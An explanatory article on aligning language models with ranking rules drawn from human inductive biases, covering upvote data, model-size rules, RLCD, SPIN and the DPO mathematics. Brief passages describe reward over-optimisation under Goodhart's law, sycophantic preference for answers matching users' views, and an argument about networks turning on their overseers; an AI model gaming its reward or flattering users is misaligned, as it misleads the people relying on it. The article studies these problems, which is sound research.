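# Training AI on human inductive biases instead of direct human feedback

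## What inductive biases are, and how a rule differs from a label

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. To align large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, developers usually have annotators compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, then train the model to give answers like those the annotators picked. Training on human inductive biases replaces some or all of these judgements with more general assumptions that people tend to make. For example, a program can apply the assumption that the forum answer with more votes is better to thousands of pairs that no annotator has compared. Other methods in the same family build the way people weigh losses against gains into the training, or give a model the expectations that people bring to a new problem.

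How far such a stand-in can replace judgement depends on what an inductive bias is, and on how its mistakes differ from an annotator's.

### Bias, prior and value

An inductive bias is an assumption that leads a learner, human or machine, to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Learners need such assumptions because no set of examples settles by itself what to conclude about cases outside the set. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition and then broaden it in their survey of the subject. The word is not a criticism here, since a learner with no inductive bias could do little more than repeat its examples.

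AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives the example of someone who logs her energy level for a couple of days and wants to predict the days after that. She joins the readings with straight lines and extends the last line past the final reading. If her last readings were falling, this method predicts that her energy will keep falling forever. A curve that rises and falls once a day can pass through exactly the same readings, but it predicts that she will feel better tomorrow. She cannot tell from the log alone which curve is right. With more readings, the straight lines would follow the logged days more closely, but the prediction for later days would still continue in one direction forever. Most people would choose the daily curve without thinking about it because they expect tiredness to pass, and that expectation is a human inductive bias.

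The same page explains why alignment researchers care about inductive biases. Training data cover only some of the situations a powerful AI system might meet, so researchers would like the system to extend what it has learned about human values as people would. Neural networks have biases of their own, and many architectures favour slowly varying functions even before any training. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope have argued from this that a network will not learn by default to behave well in training and then turn on its overseers, since that would require an abrupt change. The argument is suggestive at best, because it is unclear how a bias towards slowly varying functions translates into a bias for or against something as high-level as treachery, but it does show how knowing a learner's biases could be useful.

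A doctor can have a prior, a cognitive bias and a value all at once, and people easily confuse the three because each inclines a person toward certain choices.

Her prior is how plausible she holds each illness to be before she sees the data at hand. When a patient coughs, she thinks of a cold before she thinks of lung cancer. In the Bayesian account of learning she multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis $h$ by the probability of the data $d$ if that hypothesis were true:

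$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

If two illnesses would explain a cough equally well, a doctor will still favor the one she considered more likely beforehand. The probabilities she started with are her prior, which is an inductive bias in numerical form. A prior can be wrong, and statistics on coughs could correct hers.

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement or choice from a stated standard of rationality. Suppose a doctor recommends an operation more readily when a leaflet gives the survival rate as 90 per cent than when it gives the death rate as 10 per cent. Psychologists call this a framing effect. It departs from the standard that two descriptions of the same odds should lead to the same choice, and the pattern in her choices counts as a bias only relative to that standard. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain,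 is another cognitive bias.

Her value is what she cares about, such as the patient's recovery. Statistics on coughs have no bearing on that. Training a machine on people's leanings is difficult because an observer sees only their choices. A man who turns down an even chance of winning 110 dollars or losing 100 may be weighing the loss wrongly by his own standards, or he may mind losing money more than he enjoys winning it.

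### How a model learns from preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This gives it language and knowledge, but not the habit of doing what a user asks. Developers usually begin to instil that habit with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given answers. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, SFT adjusts $\theta$ to raise the sum of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over a collection of good answers. However, *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model that has only seen what people like may still produce what they dislike.

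Preference pairs fill the gap. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write a preference dataset as a list of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. Developers can use the list to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out a single score $r(x,y)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its standard loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

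$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, this number is the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins. If both answers get the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss drops to about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 points and rises to about 2.13 if it trails by 2. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the loss, because it depends only on the gap.

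With the reward model in hand, developers train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers with high scores. They do not let it chase the score without restraint, and the objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally the frozen SFT model, KL measures how much the two models' answer distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalised. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the language model's answers close to them. It also stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, already had such a penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions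 with human feedback* (2022) describes applying it at every token (a word or word fragment) to guard against over-optimising the reward model.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This happens because optimisation favours whatever raises the measure, even where the measure no longer reflects what it stands for.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found that training a language model to score higher on an imperfect reward model can make its answers worse by the true measure. Later work found related effects in methods that don't use a separate reward model.

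The best known of those methods is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. They start from the fact that the objective above has a known solution. The best model gives each answer the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, up to a factor $Z(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. One can also read this backwards, from the model to the reward. Write $s_\theta(x,y)$ for the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is positive when the model makes an answer likelier than the reference model does. If $\pi_\theta$ is the best model, the reward must be

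$$r(x,y) = \beta\, s_\theta(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

When one puts this expression into the reward model's loss, the factor $Z(x)$ cancels, because only the gap between the two rewards counts. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger for pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model can degenerate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty for drifting is still implicit in the reference model, which enters the formula through $s_\theta$.

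Both losses need triples of a prompt, a winner and a loser. The mathematics is the same whether a person read both answers or a program picked the winner by counting words, so a rule based on general assumptions can pick the winner instead of an annotator.

### People, models and assumptions

Jiang and colleagues sort feedback by its source. They consider direct human feedback the most reliable, though annotators differ among themselves and may misunderstand what the researchers want. Feedback from models is cheaper. The early example is Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges which of two answers is less harmful, guided by principles that people wrote. The remaining category is feedback from inductive biases. If researchers can extract a simple rule from what people tend to assume, they can use it to simulate people's preferences. The typical example is a dataset of answers from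 online question-and-answer sites, in which the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one.

Their definition of inductive biases is loose. It covers "preferences, priors, or assumptions" that people may use in thinking, so it groups together things that the doctor's example separates. The upvote rule is an assumption about evidence, namely that votes indicate quality, and not a description of what anybody values.

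Another survey from the same year uses the term differently. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) also cites Mitchell and has a category called inductive bias, alongside imitation of another model, feedback from other models and feedback from the environment. But the assumptions in this category are about the model itself. One is that an answer tends to be right if the model gives it a high probability or reaches it often. For example, if a model solves a sum twenty times and gets 42 in fourteen of them, 42 is the best guess. Others are that a model can criticise and improve its own work, learn from examples in the prompt, do better on a hard task by splitting it up, and improve by playing against itself. These assumptions allow a model to generate its own training signal with little or no outside feedback. One weakness, which Cao and colleagues note,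 is that alignment training tends to make a model's probabilities a poorer guide to whether it is right.

The two surveys therefore classify the same work differently. Jiang and colleagues classify Constitutional AI as model feedback, while Cao and colleagues list it under inductive bias because it relies on the assumption that a model can judge its own answers. Below, "inductive bias" means an assumption that people make, or could make, about the world or about answers, which is the sense relevant to human stand-ins.

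*Sailing by the Stars* (2025) uses a newer, coarser division between human feedback and automated feedback. Automated feedback includes predefined rules such as those behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which reward a correct final result and the right format. These rules require examining the particular answer, as when a program checks a sum, whereas the upvote rule and other ranking rules, such as "the larger model's answer is better", pick a winner without examining either answer.

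### A judgement of one case and a claim about many

A label records what somebody thought of one case, while a ranking rule is a claim about a whole class of cases, most of which nobody has looked at when the developer adopts the rule. Constitutional AI is in between because its principles are general, but a model applies them to each pair of responses separately.

The obvious reason to prefer a rule is that human annotation is expensive and slow. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) gives the price of trained annotators as a reason for the growing interest in AI feedback. Once someone has devised a rule, labeling another pair requires only the two answers. But an annotator can compare any two answers she understands, while a rule about model size can't rank two answers from the same model. Models also now produce work that annotators struggle to assess. A rule can still rank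 such work, but it is hard for anyone to check whether the ranking is right.

Using a rule instead of labels also changes who decides. Annotators label each case by following the developers' instructions, whereas whoever writes a rule decides every case in advance. This matters most when there is no single right answer. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too wordy. Annotators will disagree about such an answer, and their disagreement will show up in the data. A rule that favours long answers settles the matter for both users without any record that people disagree.

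The most important difference between labels and rules is that independent errors in labels average out, while a rule repeats its errors on the same kinds of pairs. Suppose that annotators pick the better answer 70 per cent of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority of eleven annotators is then right about 92 per cent of the time, and the majority of a hundred and one is right almost always. A reward model that learns from many similar pairs pools their verdicts in much the same way, so this benefit does not require eleven verdicts on every pair. Now suppose that the rule "the longer answer is better" is also right 70 per cent of the time. Its errors fall on the pairs in which the longer answer contains padding. Applying the rule to such a pair eleven times gives the same wrong verdict each time, and applying it to a thousand more such pairs favours the padded answer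 in all of them.

*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a noisy annotator and a biased teacher. Each answer has twenty features $x$, and its true quality is a weighted sum of them, $w^{*\top}x$. The annotator compares two answers by their true quality plus new random noise each time. The teacher makes no random errors but uses the weights $w^* + \mu v$, where $v$ is a fixed direction and $\mu$ is the strength of the bias. More labels from the annotator bring a learner closer to $w^*$, while more labels from the teacher bring it closer to $w^* + \mu v$, which stays the same distance from $w^*$ however many labels the teacher gives.

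Experiments support the claim that random labeling errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on human comparisons with a seven-step scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". With a quarter of the labels replaced at random, the reward model did about as well on a standard test as with clean data, and it still learned something useful with half of them replaced. Shifting labels by one step on the scale also hardly hurt, even when every label was shifted. This doesn't show that consistent errors are harmless in general, because the method learns where the boundaries between the steps lie and can therefore absorb such a shift. Adjusting the boundaries would not correct for a preference for padding, which, unlike the shift, depends on the content of the answers.

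Mixing a small number of human labels into a large number of AI labels does not generally correct the AI judge's systematic errors either, and may even reinforce them, according to *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026). AI judges tend, for example, to favour long answers and whichever answer comes first. Xia and colleagues instead have the AI judge label the pairs that people have already labelled, measure how much the training loss changes between the two sets of labels, and subtract that difference from the loss on the large AI-labelled set. If the answers in the human-labelled and AI-labelled sets come from different models, they reweight the pairs to compensate. A developer could presumably correct a ranking rule in the same way, but would have to ask annotators to label a sample.

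The averaging argument makes annotators look better than they are, because it holds only if their errors are independent and centred on the right answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a bias that pushes many judgements in the same direction over a long period survives aggregation, even when the annotators work independently. They add that if errors are correlated, a thousand labels carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. They suggest stress among annotators as a cause, a hypothesis they plan to test but have no results for yet. The statistical point applies to any shared bias, and there is better evidence for others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists verbosity and misplaced confidence among the common sources of error in preference data, because longer answers look more helpful and people may prefer a fluent wrong answer. Sharma and colleagues, whose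 work Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise, found in existing human preference data that a response is more likely to be preferred if it matches the user's views.

Classic cognitive biases may also distort the labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* lists loss aversion, negativity bias and framing effects as possibilities, and includes a version of its method that allows people to be more cautious with strong praise than with strong criticism. The symmetric version usually did better, so this distortion seems to have been weak in the paper's data.

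So rules and labels differ only in degree. Annotators who all favour long answers produce much the same data as a rule that favours long answers. But the rule has one advantage: it is written down, so people can read it, look for cases where it might fail and test it on them. They will discover the annotators' shared preference only if they think to look for it.

A human bias can enter training in four places. The first is the ranking of answers, where the bias takes the form of a rule. ALMoST, for example, ranks a larger model's answer above a smaller one's. The second is the training objective. The loss in KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) compares each answer with a reference point, much as people see outcomes as gains or losses. The third is the learner's prior, which can make a model generalise from a handful of examples as a person would. The fourth is the inference from behaviour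 to values. A program that infers what people want from their choices needs an assumption about their mistakes. If the assumption is that they make none, the program will infer that a chess player who loses was trying to lose.

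## Rules of thumb that rank answers without a human judge

Most ranking rules date from 2021 to 2024, when researchers tried them on models small and weak by today's standards. A program can choose the preferred answer in a pair based on the votes each received, the model that wrote it, the prompt used to produce it, or whether it came from a reference text or the model in training. Human judgement still influences the ranking through the votes, prompts, filters or reference texts, sometimes more than the description of the method suggests.

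### Votes on community sites

Readers have voted on millions of answers on Stack Exchange and Reddit. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained reward models on these votes before training them on annotators' comparisons, and called the extra stage preference-model pretraining. Reward models were usually trained on only thousands or tens of thousands of human comparisons, whereas a program could rank millions of pairs by votes.

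For Stack Exchange, the program scored each answer as $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded to the nearest whole number, and added a point if the asker accepted it. It then paired answers with different scores. The logarithm and rounding often erase modest differences in votes. For example, answers with five and ten upvotes both score 3 and aren't paired unless the asker accepted one of them, while an answer with a hundred upvotes scores 7 and ranks above both. This method produced 5.8 million training pairs. Another 1.1 million came from Reddit, where the comment with more upvotes ranked higher, and 1.4 million came from Wikipedia. Wikipedia has no votes, so the researchers looked for edits that undid suspected vandalism and ranked the restored text above the vandalised text.

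The extra stage helped most when human comparisons were scarce. Askell and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on tasks such as picking the better of two summaries or the more pleasant of two situations. With only 500 pairs from the task itself, models of more than about a billion parameters did clearly better if they had trained on the web data first. Smaller models did not seem to benefit, and with 5,000 pairs the larger models' advantage shrank.

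However, a community's ranking of its answers did not carry over well to other tasks. The researchers got better results when they split each pair and trained the model to label one answer good and the other bad, without comparing them. After training on 500 pairs from the new task, this improved accuracy by about 5 percentage points. They suspected that a model has to unlearn one community's ranking before it can learn another, and they tested this with invented rankings of letter pairs. Pretraining on a slightly different ranking helped, but pretraining on a thoroughly scrambled one was worse than no pretraining. Pretraining a model only to rank also led to worse final results than skipping that stage, unless the model learned to imitate the better answer at the same time. They guessed that a model that only ranks picks up trivial features, such as length or how often certain words occur.

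This method still relies heavily on human judgement. Readers cast the votes, the researchers picked the Reddit forums they thought best, and training on annotators' comparisons came last and could override what the model had learned from the votes. But the voters did not necessarily compare the answers. A reader who upvoted one answer may never have seen the other, and may have upvoted it because it was funny.

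Votes also depend on when an answer appears. A comment posted minutes after the question can collect votes from every later reader, while one posted the next day has missed most of them. Ranking by raw votes therefore favours early comments even if they are no better.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) corrects for this. It holds about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a comment counts as preferred if it was posted after the other one and still has the higher score. The score is upvotes minus downvotes, plus one, according to *VPO* (2024). If a comment from nine in the morning has 40 points and one from two in the afternoon has 25, SHP leaves the pair out, because the morning comment may be better or may simply have had five more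 hours of readers. If the afternoon comment has 60 points, SHP includes the pair and marks that comment as preferred, because it scored higher despite having less time to collect votes. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) contrasts SHP with the older ELI5 dataset, which doesn't use timestamps.

The correction discards every pair in which the earlier comment leads, including those where it leads because it is better. Since the later comment wins every remaining pair, a model trained on them could learn to treat anything that tends to go with coming late, such as having taken longer to write, as a sign of quality.

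A timing rule also can't correct for people's reasons for voting. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared several sources of human preferences as training data, and SHP came out worst. As the amount of data grew, the models trained on SHP stopped improving or got worse, and in every model family they fell below the model without this training. HelpSteer3, for which annotators compared an assistant's answers under explicit guidelines, gave steady improvement. The paper attributes SHP's results partly to Reddit scores reflecting visibility, humour and forum norms as well as helpfulness. But SHP also consists of Reddit comments rather than an assistant's answers, so its models may have been learning the wrong kind of text, and the comparison isn't a clean test of votes against labels. The SHP models also varied more in answer length than any others in the comparison. SHP partly teaches length,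 since *Data Checklist* (2024) found that some, but not all, of the usable information in its pairs lies in the comments' relative length.

Researchers disagree on whether upvote data counts as human feedback. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists SHP among the human-labelled datasets, which it describes as the gold standard. Jiang and colleagues classify upvote data under inductive bias, which seems more accurate. The distinction matters when the votes are also used for evaluation. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* trains on four SHP forums and measures success with SteamSHP, a reward model trained partly on the same votes. If voters on those forums reward wit, a model that has become wittier will look better aligned.

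### Which model wrote the answer

A program can rank answers without human votes if it knows where they came from and one source is usually better than the other. Askell and colleagues found some evidence for this. They gave models of different sizes the same long prompt of sample conversations and had contractors choose between the models' answers. The 52-billion-parameter model won 84 per cent of the time against a model of 200 million parameters, 66 per cent against one of 3 billion, and 55 per cent against the next size down, which was about a quarter as large. They also compared each of the two largest models with itself under a shorter prompt. The longer prompt won 53 per cent of the time for the largest model and 56 per cent for the next. Preferring the larger model's answer is therefore a fairly good rule when the gap in size is wide but only slightly better than chance when it is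 narrow, and the evidence for preferring longer prompts was weak from the start.

In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023), Kim, Bae and colleagues built a training method on these observations and called the result ALMoST. They assumed that a larger model answers better than a smaller one, that a model answers better with more sample conversations in its prompt, and that good sample conversations lead to better answers than poor ones.

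To get pairs of answers, Kim and colleagues wrote ten questions by hand and had a language model produce 10,000 similar ones. Five configurations of LLaMA, a family of Meta models without alignment training, then answered each question. The configurations differed in model size and in the sample conversations in the prompt. Most used conversations that Askell and colleagues had written to show a helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) assistant. One used three conversations that Kim and colleagues had revised by hand so that the assistant answered more faithfully and at greater length, a prompt they called "Faithful". The table gives the assumed order and the results of a later check, in which GPT-4 compared each configuration's answers to 80 questions with those of Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, giving 160 verdicts per row.

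| Assumed rank | Model size | Sample conversations | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30B | 3 Faithful | 77 | 13 | 70 |
| 2 | 30B | 5 HHH | 39 | 21 | 100 |
| 3 | 13B | 3 HHH | 17 | 17 | 126 |
| 4 | 7B | 3 HHH | 12 | 14 | 134 |
| 5 | 7B | 1 HHH | 12 | 15 | 133 |
| not used | 13B | 3 Faithful | 59 | 19 | 82 |
| not used | 7B | 3 Faithful | 52 | 14 | 94 |

Five answers make ten pairs, so 10,000 questions could have yielded 100,000, but Kim and colleagues kept 13,687. The assumed order often fails on a particular question because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The researchers found that the resulting errors made the reward model's training unstable, so they used two filters to remove doubtful pairs.

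The heuristic filter discards answers containing phrases such as "I don't know". It keeps a pair only if the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, or at least longer than $M - S/2$, where $M$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of all answers to that question. The second condition keeps some pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter, so that the reward model does not just learn to prefer length. In one case, a user asked what the assistant could tell him about the moon. The 13B model replied, "What would you like to know?", while the 7B model gave a short description. The assumed order ranked the 13B model's reply higher, but the filter discarded the pair.

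The other filter is a reward model that Kim and colleagues trained on 20,000 pairs from Stack Exchange. They keep a pair only if this model ranks its answers in the assumed order. The filter therefore depends on the votes of Stack Exchange users, even though the method's main attraction is that it needs hardly any human feedback.

Neither filter checks facts. When asked about the most widely spoken language in South America, the top configuration named Spanish, put the number of speakers there at 410 million, added 17.7 million Brazilians and arrived at 537 million. A 7B configuration answered only "Spanish". The assumed order ranks the long answer above the short one, and the heuristic filter would not catch the bad arithmetic.

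Kim and colleagues trained a reward model on the 13,687 pairs and tested it on human comparisons of helpfulness that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had published in 2022. It agreed with the annotators 65.2 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent for always picking the longer answer and 71.8 per cent for a reward model trained on nearly 44,000 of the human comparisons. The rules contributed little by themselves. Without the heuristic filter, accuracy fell to 55.5 per cent, which is worse than always picking the longer answer. A reward model trained only on Stack Exchange votes scored 63.7 per cent, so on this test the synthetic data gained one and a half points over the votes that helped to filter it.

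The researchers then used the reward model to train a chat model, ALMoST. The 30B configuration with the Faithful prompt generated about 20,000 short conversations with a simulated user. It wrote four answers at each turn, and the reward model selected the one to keep. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on these conversations and trained it further by reinforcement learning. For the human evaluation, they used 80 questions and recruited three workers for each comparison between models. ALMoST won 55.0 per cent of the time against Alpaca, which was trained on outputs from OpenAI's InstructGPT, and 58.8 per cent against Dolly-v2, which was trained on human-written demonstrations. Against Vicuna, which was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, it won a quarter of the comparisons, tied a quarter and lost half.

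The workers agreed with one another only moderately. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.41 overall, 0.61 for the comparison with Dolly-v2 and only 0.34 for the one with Alpaca. The lead over Alpaca is not secure, since 55 per cent of 80 questions is 44 questions. The evaluation does support the claim that a model trained on rule-ranked pairs could keep up with models of its day that had learned from human demonstrations or from InstructGPT.

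The table shows where the size rule fails. The 7B model with the Faithful prompt won 52 of its 160 comparisons with Alpaca, while the 30B model with the ordinary prompt won 39. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4 compared each model with Alpaca and not with the other, but the gap is hard to reconcile with the rule that larger models answer better. Three good sample conversations apparently helped more than a fourfold increase in parameters. The mistake did not damage the training data, because Kim and colleagues used the Faithful prompt only with the largest model, so no pair set a well-prompted small model against a badly prompted large one. A developer who applied the size rule to an arbitrary collection of models could end up with such pairs. The last two configurations in the ranking, which differ only in whether the prompt holds one conversation or three, did equally well, so pairs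 between them can't have been much better than noise.

Kim and colleagues count 18 human annotations in their method: ten seed questions and eight sample conversations. By their own figures, the conversations matter most. They don't count the votes that the second filter is based on, or their judgment of what a failed answer looks like, which they wrote into the first filter.

OpenChat, an open-source chat model from the same year, relied on a coarser version of the same assumption. Its developers trained it on conversations that users had shared online, some with GPT-4 and more with the weaker GPT-3.5. They treated all the GPT-4 conversations as better, without ranking individual answers, and labeled each conversation with its source during training. When people use the model, it always gets the GPT-4 label. This method doesn't need two answers to the same question, but it treats even a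 poor GPT-4 answer as a good example. The idea of ranking by source was still in use in 2025, when Olmo 3's developers used a related method called delta learning.

### Opposite prompts

ALMoST requires models that differ in quality. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, uses one model to generate both good and bad replies by changing the prompt. The program takes a conversation and asks for the assistant's next reply twice, once with a short note that calls for a harmless response and once with a note that calls for a harmful one. It then labels the first reply as chosen and the second as rejected without anyone reading them.

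In one example from Yang and colleagues, a user wants to spread a damaging claim about somebody. Under the harmless prompt, the model replied that this was a bad idea and that the claim was probably false. Under the harmful prompt, it told the user to go ahead. Yang and colleagues compare this with ordinary AI feedback, in which the model answers the same prompt twice and then judges its own answers. Both answers helped the user, yet the model gave one a 58 per cent chance of being better. When two answers are nearly alike, the model's judgment is mostly noise. Opposite prompts make the answers differ more, so the label is more often right.

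The notes have to differ in the intended respect and in as little else as possible. If the harmful prompt were also longer or ruder, its answers might differ in length or tone too, and a reward model could learn that difference instead. For this reason, Yang and colleagues changed only a few words in parentheses before the assistant's reply. They wrote 16 pairs of these phrases for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and three for a third task, writing story outlines. Each task had about 40,000 starting prompts.

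They used the resulting pairs to train LLaMA-7B and had people compare its answers with those of models trained in other ways, on 200 examples per comparison. The judges used an eight-point scale, rescaled so that the two models' average scores add up to 9 and 4.5 each is a draw. When a 7B model wrote the training pairs, RLCD beat AI feedback by 5.62 to 3.38 on harmlessness and by 5.88 to 3.12 on helpfulness. Its advantage nearly disappeared when a 30B model wrote them, with scores of 4.71 to 4.29 on harmlessness and 4.51 to 4.49 on helpfulness.

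A further test suggests why. Yang and colleagues kept the answers from the opposite prompts but had the model judge which was better, instead of ranking them by prompt. With the 7B model this worked much worse, and GPT-4 preferred the original method on harmlessness in 86 per cent of cases. With the 30B model that share was 55 per cent, and GPT-4 preferred the judged version for story outlines. A small model could apparently write a bad answer on request even when it could not reliably recognise one. Current models are far stronger than LLaMA-30B, so the case for ranking by prompt instead of using a judge is probably weaker now than in 2023, though Yang and colleagues did not test larger models.

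The RLCD paper also tested a model fine-tuned on the good answers alone. On harmlessness, with 7B data, this model did as well as RLCD (4.49 to 4.51), so the deliberately bad answers added nothing that the judges could see. They did improve helpfulness, where RLCD won by 5.73 to 3.27.

The assumption fails if the model ignores the note or the note is irrelevant to the question. Asked for the capital of France, a model may say "Paris" under both prompts, and the program will still mark one "Paris" as chosen and the other as rejected. The assumption also fails if people and the model interpret the word in the note differently. On the human comparisons of harmlessness from Anthropic's dataset, the reward model trained on pairs from a 7B model agreed with annotators 52.4 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance, and the one trained on pairs from a 30B model agreed 55.9 per cent of the time.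 The reward models trained on AI feedback did worse, at below 50 per cent. Yet people found the finished model less harmful than the models it was compared with. Yang and colleagues point out that the human labels may contain errors and biases, so low agreement doesn't show whether the reward model or the annotators were wrong.

Human judgement enters RLCD in very few places. People wrote the conversations that RLCD starts from, and the researchers wrote the contrasting phrases. For helpfulness, a single pair of phrases determines the ranking within every pair of answers, and the meaning of "helpful" depends on what the model learned from its training text.

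### Reference text over model text

Developers who fine-tune a model already have a set of good answers, and they can produce worse ones by asking the model the same questions. Askell and colleagues tried this on Reddit data by replacing the lower-ranked comment in each pair with text from a model, so that the human comment always ranked higher. Training on these pairs prepared models for other tasks better than training on pairs of human comments did, possibly because those tasks also contained text from models.

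Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, turned the idea into a repeated procedure called SPIN. It starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on a set of reference answers. The current model $\pi_t$ answers the same prompts again. The next model trains on pairs in which the reference answer $y$ is the winner and the model's own answer $y'$ the loser, then produces new losers for the following round. The loss is

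$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\Big(\lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\Big)\Big], \qquad \ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$$

This has the same form as the DPO loss, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ and the previous round's model as the reference model, but the pairs come from a different source.

The pairs become less useful for training as the model gets closer to the reference answers. Once the model produces every answer exactly as often as the reference data do, winner and loser come from the same distribution, so for any two answers $a$ and $b$, the program will mark $a$ as the winner as often as $b$. If the new model favours $a$ by a margin of 2, its loss averages about 1.13 over the two cases, against 0.69 if it favours neither. Any preference raises the average loss, so the model does best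 by staying as it is. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for every convex, decreasing loss of this kind, and that if the model does not yet match the reference data, it can still lower the loss for a suitable choice of $\lambda$.

They also derive what an ideal round of training does:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

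Here $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the reference answers. Training makes an answer more likely if it is more common in the reference data than in the model's output, and less likely if it is rarer there. The formula does not take the answer's quality into account. If the reference answers to a question are right 70 per cent of the time and the model's are right 90 per cent of the time, then with $\lambda = 2$ one ideal round lowers the model to about 82 per cent, the next lowers it to about 77, and further rounds bring it closer to 70. Training makes the model worse in this case because the rule "the reference answer is better" is false on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of target answers limits what the method can achieve.

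In their experiment the model was still well below that ceiling. They started from a 7B model, used 50,000 prompts and ran four rounds. The average score on six standard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16. It gained 2.66 points in the first round, 1.32 in the second and less in each later round. More supervised fine-tuning on the original data raised the score by less than one point, so the improvement did not come just from seeing the reference answers again. After the first round, the model already did about as well as one trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.

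Chen and colleagues describe the winning answers as human, but the ones in this experiment came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models. SPIN was in effect ranking a stronger model's text above a weaker one's, much as ALMoST did. In one example, about how people in Southampton get to work, the reference answer said that it had no current data but that buses were historically the most popular. The model had given exact percentages, including 55 per cent for cars, which it may well have made up. After one round of training, it dropped the percentages and hedged as the reference did. The model would have learned to put buses first just as readily if most people in Southampton drive, even though its new answer looks more honest.

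How much human judgement remains in SPIN depends on who wrote the reference answers. If experts wrote them, every pair contains an expert's idea of a good answer, but not the expert's opinion of the model's attempt. If another model wrote them, the human judgement comes from the choice of that model and any feedback used to train it.

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) keeps more of it. The method, APO for short, addresses the problem that a reward model learns from one set of answers while the language model moves on to others. Normally developers would have to pay annotators to compare the new answers. APO instead updates the two models in turn. The language model trains for higher scores, and the reward model then trains to score "golden" reference answers above the language model's latest ones. The reward model's loss has two parts:

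$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(\text{golden over sampled}) + \beta_2\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(\text{human comparisons})$$

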